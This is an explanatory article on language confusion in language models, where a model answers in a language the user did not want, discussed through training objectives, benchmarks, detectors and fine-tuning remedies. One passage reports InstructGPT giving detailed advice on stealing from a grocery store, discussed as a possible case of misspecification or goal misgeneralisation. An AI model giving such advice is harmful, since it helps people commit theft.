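# Responding in the Wrong Language as a Case of Objective Misspecification

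## What language confusion is and how training objectives are specified

Language confusion is an error in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, switches into a language the user did not ask for. Suppose someone asks in Arabic how much flour to use for six people if a recipe for four takes 500 grams. The model correctly and politely explains in English that the answer is 750 grams. A user who can't read English would understand little beyond the number.

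Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, named this error language confusion and built the first systematic test of it, with prompts in 15 languages. When they gave Arabic prompts to Llama 2 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, only 0.3% of its answers stayed in Arabic on every line. Meta's later Llama 3.1 reached 98.9% on the same prompts. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still treats language confusion as a basic obstacle to testing models across languages, because an answer in the wrong language gives evaluators no text to grade in the right one.

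Language confusion can affect a full response, a line or a single word, and Marchisio and colleagues give a real example of each. In the full-response example, a user asked Llama 3 70B Instruct in Japanese for a short article on rowing exercise, and the model wrote all of it in English, including the title. In the line-level example, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B began listing the household uses of oil in Chinese, the user's language, but switched to German partway through the entry on cooking. In the word-level example, Cohere's Command R wrote a Korean lesson on digital citizenship with the English word "would" in the middle of a sentence.

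They also distinguish two settings. In the monolingual setting, the user, like the cook, writes in the language they want and doesn't explicitly ask for it. In the cross-lingual setting, the user writes in one language and asks for another, as in an English prompt that ends with "Reply in Turkish". Machine translation researchers had long known of a problem related to the second case. *OLA* (2026) traces it under its older name, off-target translation, in which a system is told to translate into one language but produces another.

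Language confusion does not include code-switching, the natural alternation of languages by people who speak both. A Japanese writer who puts the Latin letters "AI" into a Japanese sentence has made no mistake. Linguists call the place where a bilingual speaker changes languages a switch point. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) borrow from that research to study its erroneous counterpart, the "confusion point" at which a model's text first leaves the wanted language. Whether a change of language is an error depends on what the user wanted, so the change alone is not enough to identify confusion.

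### What each stage of training scores

Developers train a language model in stages. Each stage has an objective, a quantity that the training procedure raises or lowers by adjusting the model's weights. A simple way to inspect each objective is to ask whether answering the cook's question in English would have given the model a worse score.

In **pretraining**, the model reads an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Arabic sentences are mostly followed by more Arabic, so a model that expects English after them usually has a higher loss. But web pages also contain translations, and nothing in the objective represents a person waiting for a reply. Marchisio and colleagues found that the pretrained version of Command R,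 given an instruction in a language other than English, often translated the instruction instead of carrying it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting web text is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

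**Supervised fine-tuning** keeps the token-by-token loss but changes the text. The model now imitates example answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the answer so far. If the examples pair Arabic questions with Arabic answers, every English token the model would have preferred adds to the loss. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore score answer language quite strictly, though only on the prompts it contains. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, and their data as a whole was more than 96% English. An English answer to an English question fits the rule "answer in the user's language" and the rule "answer in English" equally well.

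**Preference tuning** replaces imitation with comparison. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single score $r$, by minimising the following loss over pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

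Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other answer's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model it started from.

Answer language affects the reward model's score only if whoever compares the answers notices it and takes it into account. The contractors also recorded twelve properties of each answer, including overall quality, invented facts, sexual content and the expression of moral judgments. Language was not one of the twelve, although a contractor could have marked an English reply to an Arabic question as a failure to follow the instruction. Some developers now use an AI judge, a language model prompted to choose between answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*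 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek built 66,000 training pairs this way for the reasoning model of that name. DeepSeek prompted the judge to weigh correctness, helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity and missing information, but did not mention language. A judge may still find an English reply unhelpful to an Arabic speaker, but the prompt does not ensure that it will.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** replaces opinion with a program that checks the final answer against a reference. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Its experimental model R1-Zero received one further reward, for placing its reasoning between designated tags. Under such a scheme, a correct answer of "750" receives full marks whatever language the surrounding text is in. Such schemes are still in use. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik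 and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers rewarded it on mathematics, structured output, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions, with no term for language or script in any of the four.

### How GRPO turns a score into training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of the older algorithm PPO. PPO needs a second large model to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO saves that expense by sampling a group of $G$ answers to one prompt (16 in R1-Zero's case) and grading each against the others. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

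$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each update.

Suppose that in a group of four answers to the flour question, two correctly give 750, one in Arabic and one in English, and two give a wrong number. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the Arabic and English solutions both get +1 and the wrong answers get −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO assigns one value to the whole completion, so every token in a correct Arabic answer gets +1, including any stray English word.

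Suppose instead that all four answers are correct and two are in English. The rewards are then equal, so every numerator is zero and the group provides no signal about which language to use. But if the two correct answers happen to be in English and the two wrong ones in Arabic, the update favours English along with correctness, even though nobody decided to reward English. Training can therefore change a behaviour even when the reward does not measure it.

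The GRPO objective bears on language indirectly through its penalty for diverging from a reference model, since divergence could erode a habit of replying in Arabic. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Among later variants, Raj and colleagues compare each answer with the mean of the remaining answers, and *OR Else* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a correction for a bias that can favour longer responses. Neither change makes a correct English answer score lower than a correct Arabic one, which would require a different reward.

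### Four diagnoses of one wrong answer

The training objective may have rewarded the English reply, but there are three competing explanations.

*Objective misspecification* is a mismatch between what the designers want and what the training objective scores. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adopts three terms that help locate it. The ideal objective describes the behaviour the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's resulting behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives. On this account, the cook's developers wanted a correct answer in Arabic but built a reward for a correct answer in any language. Answer language was an omitted requirement, something users want that the objective does not score, so the remedy is to change the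 score.

The English reply might instead reflect a *lack of capability*, meaning that the model could not write decent Arabic. Shah and colleagues provisionally propose that a model is capable of a task if a little prompting or fine-tuning gets it to do the task well quickly, compared with learning from scratch. If a handful of Arabic examples fixed the problem in the cook's model, it could already write Arabic. If they did not, it needs more Arabic training text, and a new reward term would mostly penalize it for failing at something it cannot do. The evidence from at least one model leans against this diagnosis. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that at points of confusion in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a token in the right language was among the three most likely 99.29% of the time.

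In *goal misgeneralisation*, the score is right but the model learns the wrong goal from it. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a game-playing agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, though it still steered around every obstacle. Similarly, a language model's graders might have marked down an English reply to an Arabic question but hardly ever seen one, because nearly every prompt was in English. Replying in English earned full marks throughout training, so the model did the same with the cook. The natural fix would be more varied prompts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this case should be distinguished from incapacity. General improvements that help an incompetent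 system may only make a misdirected one more effective at pursuing the wrong goal, which here would mean replying in better English.

The last diagnosis, *underspecification*, concerns the training procedure more than any single model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data resembling the training data. These models can behave quite differently in use, and which one the developers get may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. Developers could test for this by training the cook's model several times, changing only the seed. If some copies answer in Arabic and others in English, the procedure did not determine the response language. If every copy answers in English, the cause is more likely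 structural and shared by all of them.

These categories overlap. Shah and colleagues trace goal misgeneralisation to feedback that several goals fit equally well, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that misspecification often comes from under-specification and can occur together with misgeneralisation. One practical way to separate the two is to ask what score the English reply would have received if it had come up in training. A reward of 1, the same as for Arabic, means the objective was at fault, while a low score points to generalisation, because the objective would have penalised the reply but training never gave it the chance.

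Even that question can be hard to answer after the fact. InstructGPT once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, and Shah and colleagues first read this as misgeneralisation from training on mostly innocent questions. But the contractors who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they might well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the objective was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not settle on an explanation.

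There is also a dispute over whether the objective is only the formula or also includes the prompts developers choose. Fine-tuning on English prompts alone has a sound objective and a gap in its data under the narrower definition, but leaving out Arabic is itself a misspecification under the broader one. The broader definition is defensible, but almost any failure to generalise could then count as misspecification. The narrower definition makes a more testable claim, and verifiable rewards that ignore language fit it best.

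Answer language is a good place to test that claim because it is simple in most other respects. People agree unusually closely on the intent, since an Arabic speaker who asks in Arabic nearly always wants an answer in Arabic. The agreement weakens when users mix languages in the prompt, the case *OLA* studies, because the model then has to infer the wanted language from context. Software can easily identify the language of a passage. Harm is harder to judge, and Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because the question took too much guesswork. The stakes are also low, since researchers can provoke thousands of wrong-language replies without endangering anyone. Such replies still cause problems for users, and *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) stresses that this is true even where the error is infrequent.

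The diagnosis still needs an argument. Raj and colleagues come close to it when they propose, as a hypothesis to test, that gaps in what the reward covers explain their model's losses in Indian languages. DeepSeek warned that R1 might answer in English when users write in languages other than English or Chinese, and suggested that the cause may be a pretrained model built mainly on those two languages. R1's reward included a term for consistent language in its reasoning, but every question in its reinforcement learning was in Chinese or English. The cook's question was therefore outside both the main languages of pretraining and the prompts that the reward scored, so we can't tell from an English reply alone which gap caused it.

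## How wrong-language answers are detected and counted

To count wrong-language answers, researchers need software that identifies the language of a text, and many use fastText, a small and fast text classifier. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that tools built on fastText have become the standard way to sort large collections of text by language. FastText stores a list of numbers for each word in its training data and for short runs of letters within words. To classify a new text, it adds up the lists for the words and letter runs in the text and picks the language that best fits the total. The letter runs help with words that were absent from the training data. For example, "sch" and "ung" point to German.

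### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere built their Language Confusion Benchmark around this tool. The benchmark covers Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The monolingual part has 2,600 prompts, and the cross-lingual part has 4,500 English prompts that each ask for an answer in one of the other 14 languages. Most prompts come from existing collections, but annotators wrote some for the benchmark, including a set of complex English requests with a median length of 159 words.

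The team removed prompts that would have made detection unreliable, such as multiple-choice questions, requests for lists or code, and anything answerable in a word or phrase. They would probably have removed the cook's question about flour too, since "750 grams" answers it. They also removed questions about American presidents, national parks and brands, because a good Korean answer might contain English names that look like errors.

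Each model writes up to 100 tokens per prompt, and the answer goes through two checks. The line check splits the answer at line breaks and runs fastText on every line of more than four words. The word check depends on the script. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, it looks for words from an English dictionary, excluding capitalised entries, which are often names or acronyms. This would catch the stray "would" in Command R's Korean lesson. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters outside that script's range in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. It can therefore find a Russian word in a Spanish answer, but not an English word.

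A single error fails the whole answer, on the grounds that even one can make a reply hard to understand. If $R$ is the set of all answers, $E_L$ the answers with at least one wrong line and $E_W$ the answers with at least one wrong word, the line-level pass rate (LPR) and word-level pass rate (WPR) are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}.$$

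The word-level rate leaves out answers that have already failed the line check, because a line of English would otherwise count as a row of wrong words as well. The benchmark's summary score, the language confusion pass rate (LCPR), is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}}.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 of them contain a line in the wrong language. Its line-level pass rate is 80%. If 8 of the other 80 answers contain a stray English word, its word-level pass rate is 72 out of 80, or 90%. The harmonic mean of the two rates is 84.7%, but only 72 of the 100 answers are free of both errors. The share of error-free answers is the product of the two rates, and the harmonic mean is never lower than that product, so reading 84.7% as the share of acceptable answers overestimates the model.

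The harmonic mean helps in extreme cases. Marchisio and colleagues describe a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in Arabic. Its word-level pass rate is 100%, because only the Arabic answer is checked and it contains no English, but its combined score is 2%.

In the 2024 benchmark results, the models fell into two groups on monolingual prompts. OpenAI's models, Cohere's models and Llama 3.1 all had line-level pass rates of about 99%. Llama 2, Llama 3 and the two Mistral models averaged between 46% and 73%, with large differences between languages. Mistral Large, for example, passed 100% of the time in French and 19% in Hindi. Cross-lingual prompts were harder for nearly all the models. Cohere's Command R+ Refresh scored highest, at 95.4%, and GPT-4o scored 92.4%, though its score fell to 82.1% on the complex prompts.

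### Rates since 2025

The benchmark is still in use. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a later model, gives cross-lingual line-level pass rates of 93.0% for Command A and 75.9% for Mistral Large 2. Cohere's scores may not be typical, because its own researchers had named the fault and it had more reason than most companies to train against it. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applied the same measure to six small models (4 billion parameters or fewer). Performance on tasks such as topic classification was not consistently related to how often a model switched into another language, which is some evidence against attributing the fault to a model's general weakness.

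A test on which good models score 99% can't separate them very well, and it can miss rare mistakes. Alibaba's Qwen team built a narrower test for *Language Confusion Gate*. The team also objected that some of the older benchmark's prompts call for natural code-switching and that its detector sometimes mislabels text. They started from FLORES+, a collection of sentences with reference translations, and kept only those whose translation into a language such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean or Thai contained no Latin letters. On the resulting test, FLORES-NO-LATIN, any Latin letter in a model's translation counts as an error. The team counted stray Chinese and Japanese characters separately.

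They ran 14 chat models on it, including the following:

| Model | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 0.99% | 1.74% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

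All 14 models produced stray Latin letters, and only Claude Sonnet 4 produced no stray Chinese or Japanese characters. These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about later models. The rates also come from translations of single sentences, and longer answers would give each model more chances to produce stray characters.

The errors can be as small as a single word or character. A conference poster for *Language Confusion Gate* shows Claude Sonnet 4 leaving the English word "with" in a Hebrew sentence about animals with scales and claws. GPT-5-Chat put a Chinese word for "processing" into a Thai sentence about antiques, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote the "North" of "North Atlantic" as a Chinese character in a Korean sentence. A reader could probably guess the meaning of all three sentences, which was not true of the cook's English reply.

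Models also still sometimes reply entirely in the wrong language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that some recent models do not consistently answer mathematics and general-knowledge questions in the language of the prompt. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so 100% of the time in one of these tests, although a sibling model has the worst rates in the table above. These are different models, but the contrast suggests that choosing the right language for an answer and keeping every word in it are partly separate skills. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores correctness, reasoning language and answer language independently, because an answer can be correct without being in the right language, or the reverse.

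Measured rates also depend heavily on what counts as an error. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When they treated English as neutral, because technical terms and abbreviations often appear in it, 96.68% of responses passed. The pass rate dropped to 63.27% when they counted any English word as confusion. On the cross-lingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark, the same change lowered it from 93.66% to 43.88%.

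Neither figure is the true rate, because both rules misjudge some answers. A Korean answer fails the strict rule if it names the programming language Python. The lenient rule, taken literally, would pass the cook's English reply because it contains no language other than English.

Papers define the word-level pass rate (WPR) in different ways. Choo and colleagues define it as the share of all words that are in the right language, and *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same abbreviation for a similar share of tokens. A 200-word Arabic answer with one stray English word fails under the original definition but scores 99.5% as a share of words. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) also averages error rates over tokens and lines instead of failing the whole answer.

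The two measures can differ widely. When Lee and colleagues tested OLMo2-7B on answering in Korean, about 98% of its tokens were in Korean, but only 71.2% of its answers had more than nine-tenths of their sentences in nearly pure Korean. The pass rate is closer to what users experience because it reflects how many of them received a flawed answer, whereas the share of tokens measures how much of the text is wrong.

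### Where detectors fail

Very short text contains too little information for a detector to identify its language reliably. Marchisio and colleagues skip lines of four words or fewer for this reason, so their line check can miss a short English heading above an Arabic paragraph. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and then tested eight language identification tools on it. They discarded lines of fewer than 10 characters because many were too short to label meaningfully.

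Their results on the remaining text show that language identification is still far from solved. They scored the tools by F1, which combines how often a label is right with how much of each language's text the tool finds. Even counting only the languages each tool covers, the best score on this web text was 79.3 out of 100. On 76 languages that seven of the tools share, with several test sets combined, the leading tool, GlotLID, scored 91.6 and a version of fastText scored 77.7. Large language models did not do better. In a smaller comparison on those 76 languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5. On African languages, GPT-5 scored only 66.6, while GlotLID scored 90.6.

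Averages like these include many languages with little training text. The 15 languages in the Language Confusion Benchmark are easier to identify, but a detector can still mistake one for a related language. Eight of the models that Marchisio and colleagues tested averaged above 98% on monolingual prompts, and all eight had their lowest score in Indonesian, between 92% and 97%. Indonesian is very close to Malay, so fastText probably labelled some good Indonesian lines as Malay, which would mean that part of the measured confusion is detector error.

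Some text has no single correct language label. In Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' data, annotators gave two different labels to 2,043 lines, and for 1,218 of those lines both labels were kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. The Language Confusion Benchmark avoids this problem by testing only standardised languages, so it can't show whether an Egyptian user gets an answer in Egyptian Arabic.

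Names and loanwords also cause false alarms. Lee and colleagues point out that a simple rule can't distinguish a legitimate English abbreviation in a Korean sentence from a mistake. FLORES-NO-LATIN reduces this problem by including only sentences that a translator rendered without Latin letters, though another good translator might have kept a name in its original spelling.

Its script-based check also can't detect a switch between Spanish and English, because they share an alphabet, a limitation the Qwen researchers acknowledge in their method for correcting confusion. The word check in the Language Confusion Benchmark searches Korean answers only for English words, so it would miss the Chinese character in "North Atlantic" and the Ukrainian words that Choo and colleagues found in a Korean reply by Llama 3.1 8B. Such intrusions are not especially rare. When *OLA* gave five recent models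 Korean questions containing English phrases, sentences in an unrelated third language appeared in 5.4% of cases on average.

Small detector errors add up when one flagged line fails a whole answer. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean lines and its mistakes are independent. A clean answer of 30 lines then passes with probability $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. The other 26% would be wrongly counted as language confusion. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a name that causes one false flag may recur throughout the answer, so the actual share would usually be smaller. The benchmark's limit of 100 tokens also keeps most answers far below 30 lines.

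Published false-positive rates can make detectors look safer than this calculation suggests. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report a rate of 0.1% for GlotLID on the 76 shared languages. This is the average chance that a line in another language gets one particular label, such as Arabic. Each line could get any of 75 wrong labels, so about 7.5% of lines could be mislabelled if the languages were equally common. To estimate false alarms on Arabic answers, a developer needs to know how often the detector fails to recognise Arabic.

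Genuine errors accumulate in the same way. If a model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each word wrong, about 5% of its 50-word answers and 39% of its 500-word answers would contain an error. Marchisio and colleagues therefore warn that their pass rates may favour models that write less. Models that split words into more tokens may also benefit, since they fit fewer words into the 100-token limit.

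### When the right language is unclear

For all these measures, someone must first decide which language the answer should be in. In the Language Confusion Benchmark, this is the language of the prompt or the one explicitly requested. Users who mix languages rarely make their choice that clear. *OLA* found that the user stated the answer language in only 45 of 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English.

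*OLA* studies requests where the instruction is in Korean and the content is in English, or the reverse, and bases the expected reply language on the task. Explanations and summaries should be in the language of the instruction, while edits and continuations should be in the language of the content. For example, a French speaker who pastes in an English document and writes an instruction in French should get a summary in French but an edit in English. At least two annotators agreed on the expected language for 57 of 60 request templates with Korean instructions and 54 of 60 with English ones. For over 90% of the templates that were kept, at least two annotators said a reply in the wrong language would make them uncomfortable or lead them to reject it.

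Detection is harder when a correct answer can contain two languages, as when a French "Here is the revised version" introduces an edited English text. *OLA* used GPT-4o to separate such remarks from the requested content, and a manual check of 652 responses found 5 errors. *OLA* then ran fastText on each sentence and took the majority language, so that a name or technical term left in its original language would not make the answer count as wrong-language.

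For other requests, people disagree about which language the answer should be in. In a pilot, annotators disagreed about prompts such as "Write an essay about..." because their expectations changed with the language of the word "essay". The researchers turned these prompts into questions and discarded any prompt on which too few annotators agreed. The scores therefore cover the clearer cases, yet models still did poorly on some of them. When English questions contained a Korean phrase, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 24.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 21.7%. All five models were nearly perfect when the researchers named the language, so they could write it but had failed to infer that the user wanted it.

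The right language can also depend on who is asking. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models an earlier conversation that showed how well an invented user knew Korean and English, followed by a question mixing the two. Under their rule, a user with limited or working knowledge of a second language should get an answer mainly in their first language. A user with native-level command of both should get an answer in the language that supplies the question's grammar. When 25 bilingual people chose suitable answers for these users, 70.6% of their choices fitted the rule, rising to 81.4% for users with limited knowledge of the second language.

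Mixed answers were also difficult to classify. Two linguists agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of 100 answers, while the automatic detector agreed with each of them on only 75% to 77%. Most of the disagreements were over answers that the detector left undetermined, all of which the scoring counts as failures. On the 80 answers it labeled, the detector agreed with each linguist 93.75% of the time.

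The two benchmarks can score the same reply in opposite ways. Jang and colleagues took some of their questions from *OLA*, which expects a Korean answer to a mainly Korean question with a few English words. Their own rule requires an English answer if the user is an English speaker with limited Korean. The Korean model EXAONE 3.5 mostly followed the grammar of the question and answered in Korean, as *OLA* expects. Under Jang and colleagues' rule, its pass rate for these users was 2.0%.

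## How fine-tuning and word choice produce wrong-language answers

Testing a model before and after its developers teach it to chat is one way to find out whether it can write a language. Marchisio and colleagues did this in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B kept every line in the right language in 98.5% of its answers. After Meta's fine-tuning, it did so in only 6.0%, and in Korean the share fell from 100% to zero. Llama 3 70B fell from 94.7% to 12.1%. Cohere's models improved, with Command R rising from 85.9% to 99.6% and the larger Command R+ from 78.4% to 99.2%.

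So Llama 2 could produce Korean, and after tuning it no longer did. These rates measure language, not quality, so a base model that only rephrased a Korean question in Korean would pass. Shah and colleagues use a more demanding test of capability, which is whether a little prompting gets the model to do the task well. Marchisio and colleagues came close to running it when they put five worked questions and answers before each prompt to Command R Base. The examples were not in the desired language, so the model could not pass by copying theirs. With no change to the model's weights, the monolingual pass rate across all 15 languages rose from 86.2% to 99.0%, and the pass rate on English prompts that asked for another language rose from 1.1% to 95.0%.

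That is strong evidence that models can answer in the benchmark's languages, all of which have plenty of text online. We can infer little from it about languages with much less online text.

### Which examples the model imitates

Marchisio and colleagues suspected that Meta had tuned Llama mainly on English. To test this, they tuned two versions of Command R Base, using supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning. They tuned one version on English examples only. For the other, they added multilingual examples, mostly machine-translated, which made up 10% of the supervised data and 50% of the preference data.

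| Training of Command R Base | Line-level pass rate, monolingual | Word-level pass rate, monolingual | Line-level pass rate, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| English supervised fine-tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| The same, then English preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10% multilingual | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| The same, then preference tuning, 50% multilingual | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

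The two supervised versions started from the same model and used the same kind of loss, but a modest change in the examples moved the monolingual line-level rate by about 20 points. The multilingual version was also trained on more examples in total, but extra English examples probably would not have had the same effect.

English-only supervised tuning had opposite effects in different languages, which the averages don't show. It cut the rate from 94.9% to 54.1% in Arabic and from 94.2% to 66.7% in Korean, but raised it from 74.0% to 96.0% in Italian and from 68.1% to 82.0% in Chinese. Tuning may have taught the base model to carry out an instruction instead of translating it, which would help in any language, while also encouraging it to answer in English. The balance between these two effects could easily differ from one language to the next.

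The cross-lingual column fits this reading, since English-only tuning produced almost all of the improvement there. A model that has learned to follow English instructions can follow "Reply in French" like any other instruction, but the cook didn't explicitly ask for Arabic.

*Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), a study of how to build a Finnish chat model, reports a similar result. After supervised tuning on English alone, the model could follow Finnish instructions but answered in Finnish less than half the time. Adding a fifth of the available Finnish examples brought the rate above 93%, and adding more made little difference. The model still tended to mix Finnish and English when asked for a structured format such as JSON, which suggests that examples of ordinary answers did not cover every kind of request.

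However, English-only tuning does not always have this effect. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) describes 12 models, each tuned on a single language. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models consistently answered in the language of the instruction, whichever language they had been tuned on. They noted that this contradicted earlier work. Since they did not use a benchmark to check the language, they could have missed small errors, but they are unlikely to have overlooked a model that answered everything in English.

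The most likely explanation is that the models already differed before fine-tuning. English examples fit both "answer in the user's language" and "answer in English", so fine-tuning on them leaves in place whichever rule pretraining made more natural for the model. This is underspecification in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, except that the starting model determines the result rather than the random seed.

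### Why preference tuning adds stray words

Preference tuning lowered the word-level rate in both versions of Command R Base, from 96.2% to 90.9% with English data and from 95.5% to 93.4% with multilingual data. The second drop, of 2.1 points, is less certain because the finished Command R's word-level rate varied by 1.4 points when Marchisio and colleagues ran it five times.

Their proposed cause comes from research on direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

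$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ is a constant. Only the gap between the two terms matters. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the gap has widened by 3 and the loss improves, even though the model has become less likely to give the answer people liked. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured this on a whole test set and found that the average likelihood of both answers fell after DPO.

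The probability that the preferred answer loses has to go to other text. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this loss likelihood displacement and traces it to pairs whose two answers have similar representations inside the model, so that lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one. It also examines a rival account by Ren and Sutherland, in which lowering the probability of a rejected answer mostly moves probability to tokens that were already likely. In the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, the preferred answer can never lose probability, so their account can't be the full explanation.

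Marchisio and colleagues suggest, only as a plausible hypothesis, that preference tuning makes the tokens it trains on less likely, including common English words, so rare and unseen tokens become relatively more likely. But the word check for the six languages behind these figures looks for English words, and if common English words had become less likely, Arabic and Korean answers should have contained fewer of them, not more. The hypothesis might still hold if the English words in those answers were mostly rarer ones, or if the Arabic and Korean words lost even more probability, but the pass rates can't show whether either happened.

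Other results do suggest that DPO is poorly suited to correcting wrong-language answers. In the Finnish study, it did not raise the rate of Finnish answers above the level reached with supervised fine-tuning.

### Penalising the wrong language

Lee and colleagues blame the supervised loss itself. They argue that it rewards the correct token without explicitly penalising a switch of language. This needs some care, because raising one token's probability necessarily lowers the rest. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. If the model assigns probability $p_v$ to token $v$, the derivative of the supervised loss with respect to that token's logit is

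$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y],$$

where $y$ is the token in the example answer and the last term is 1 for that token and 0 for all others.

Suppose the next word in the cook's example answer is Arabic, and the model gives it a probability of 50%, an Arabic synonym 30% and an English word 20%. Training raises the first word's logit in proportion to 0.5 and lowers the synonym's in proportion to 0.3 and the English word's in proportion to 0.2. The English word's logit therefore falls less than the synonym's, even though the synonym would have been acceptable. The loss treats both only as tokens that were not in the example.

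To see whether models learn to disfavour mixed text, Lee and colleagues followed two families of open models, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, through pretraining. They measured the loss on clean Korean answers and on answers that mixed in other languages. Both losses fell steadily, and in OLMo2 the gap between them did not widen, even at 7 billion parameters. The lack of widening is evidence that pretraining does not teach a growing preference for clean text. The falling losses alone would prove little, since a model that is getting better at Korean and English should predict both kinds of text better.

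Their remedy was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds a comparison to the supervised loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the answer's probability averaged over its tokens, and Lee and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.1. They trained on about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a preferred Korean answer and a rejected English counterpart. One prompt asks for travel tips, and the rejected answer gives much the same tips in English. Because the two answers differ in little besides language, the penalty targets language.

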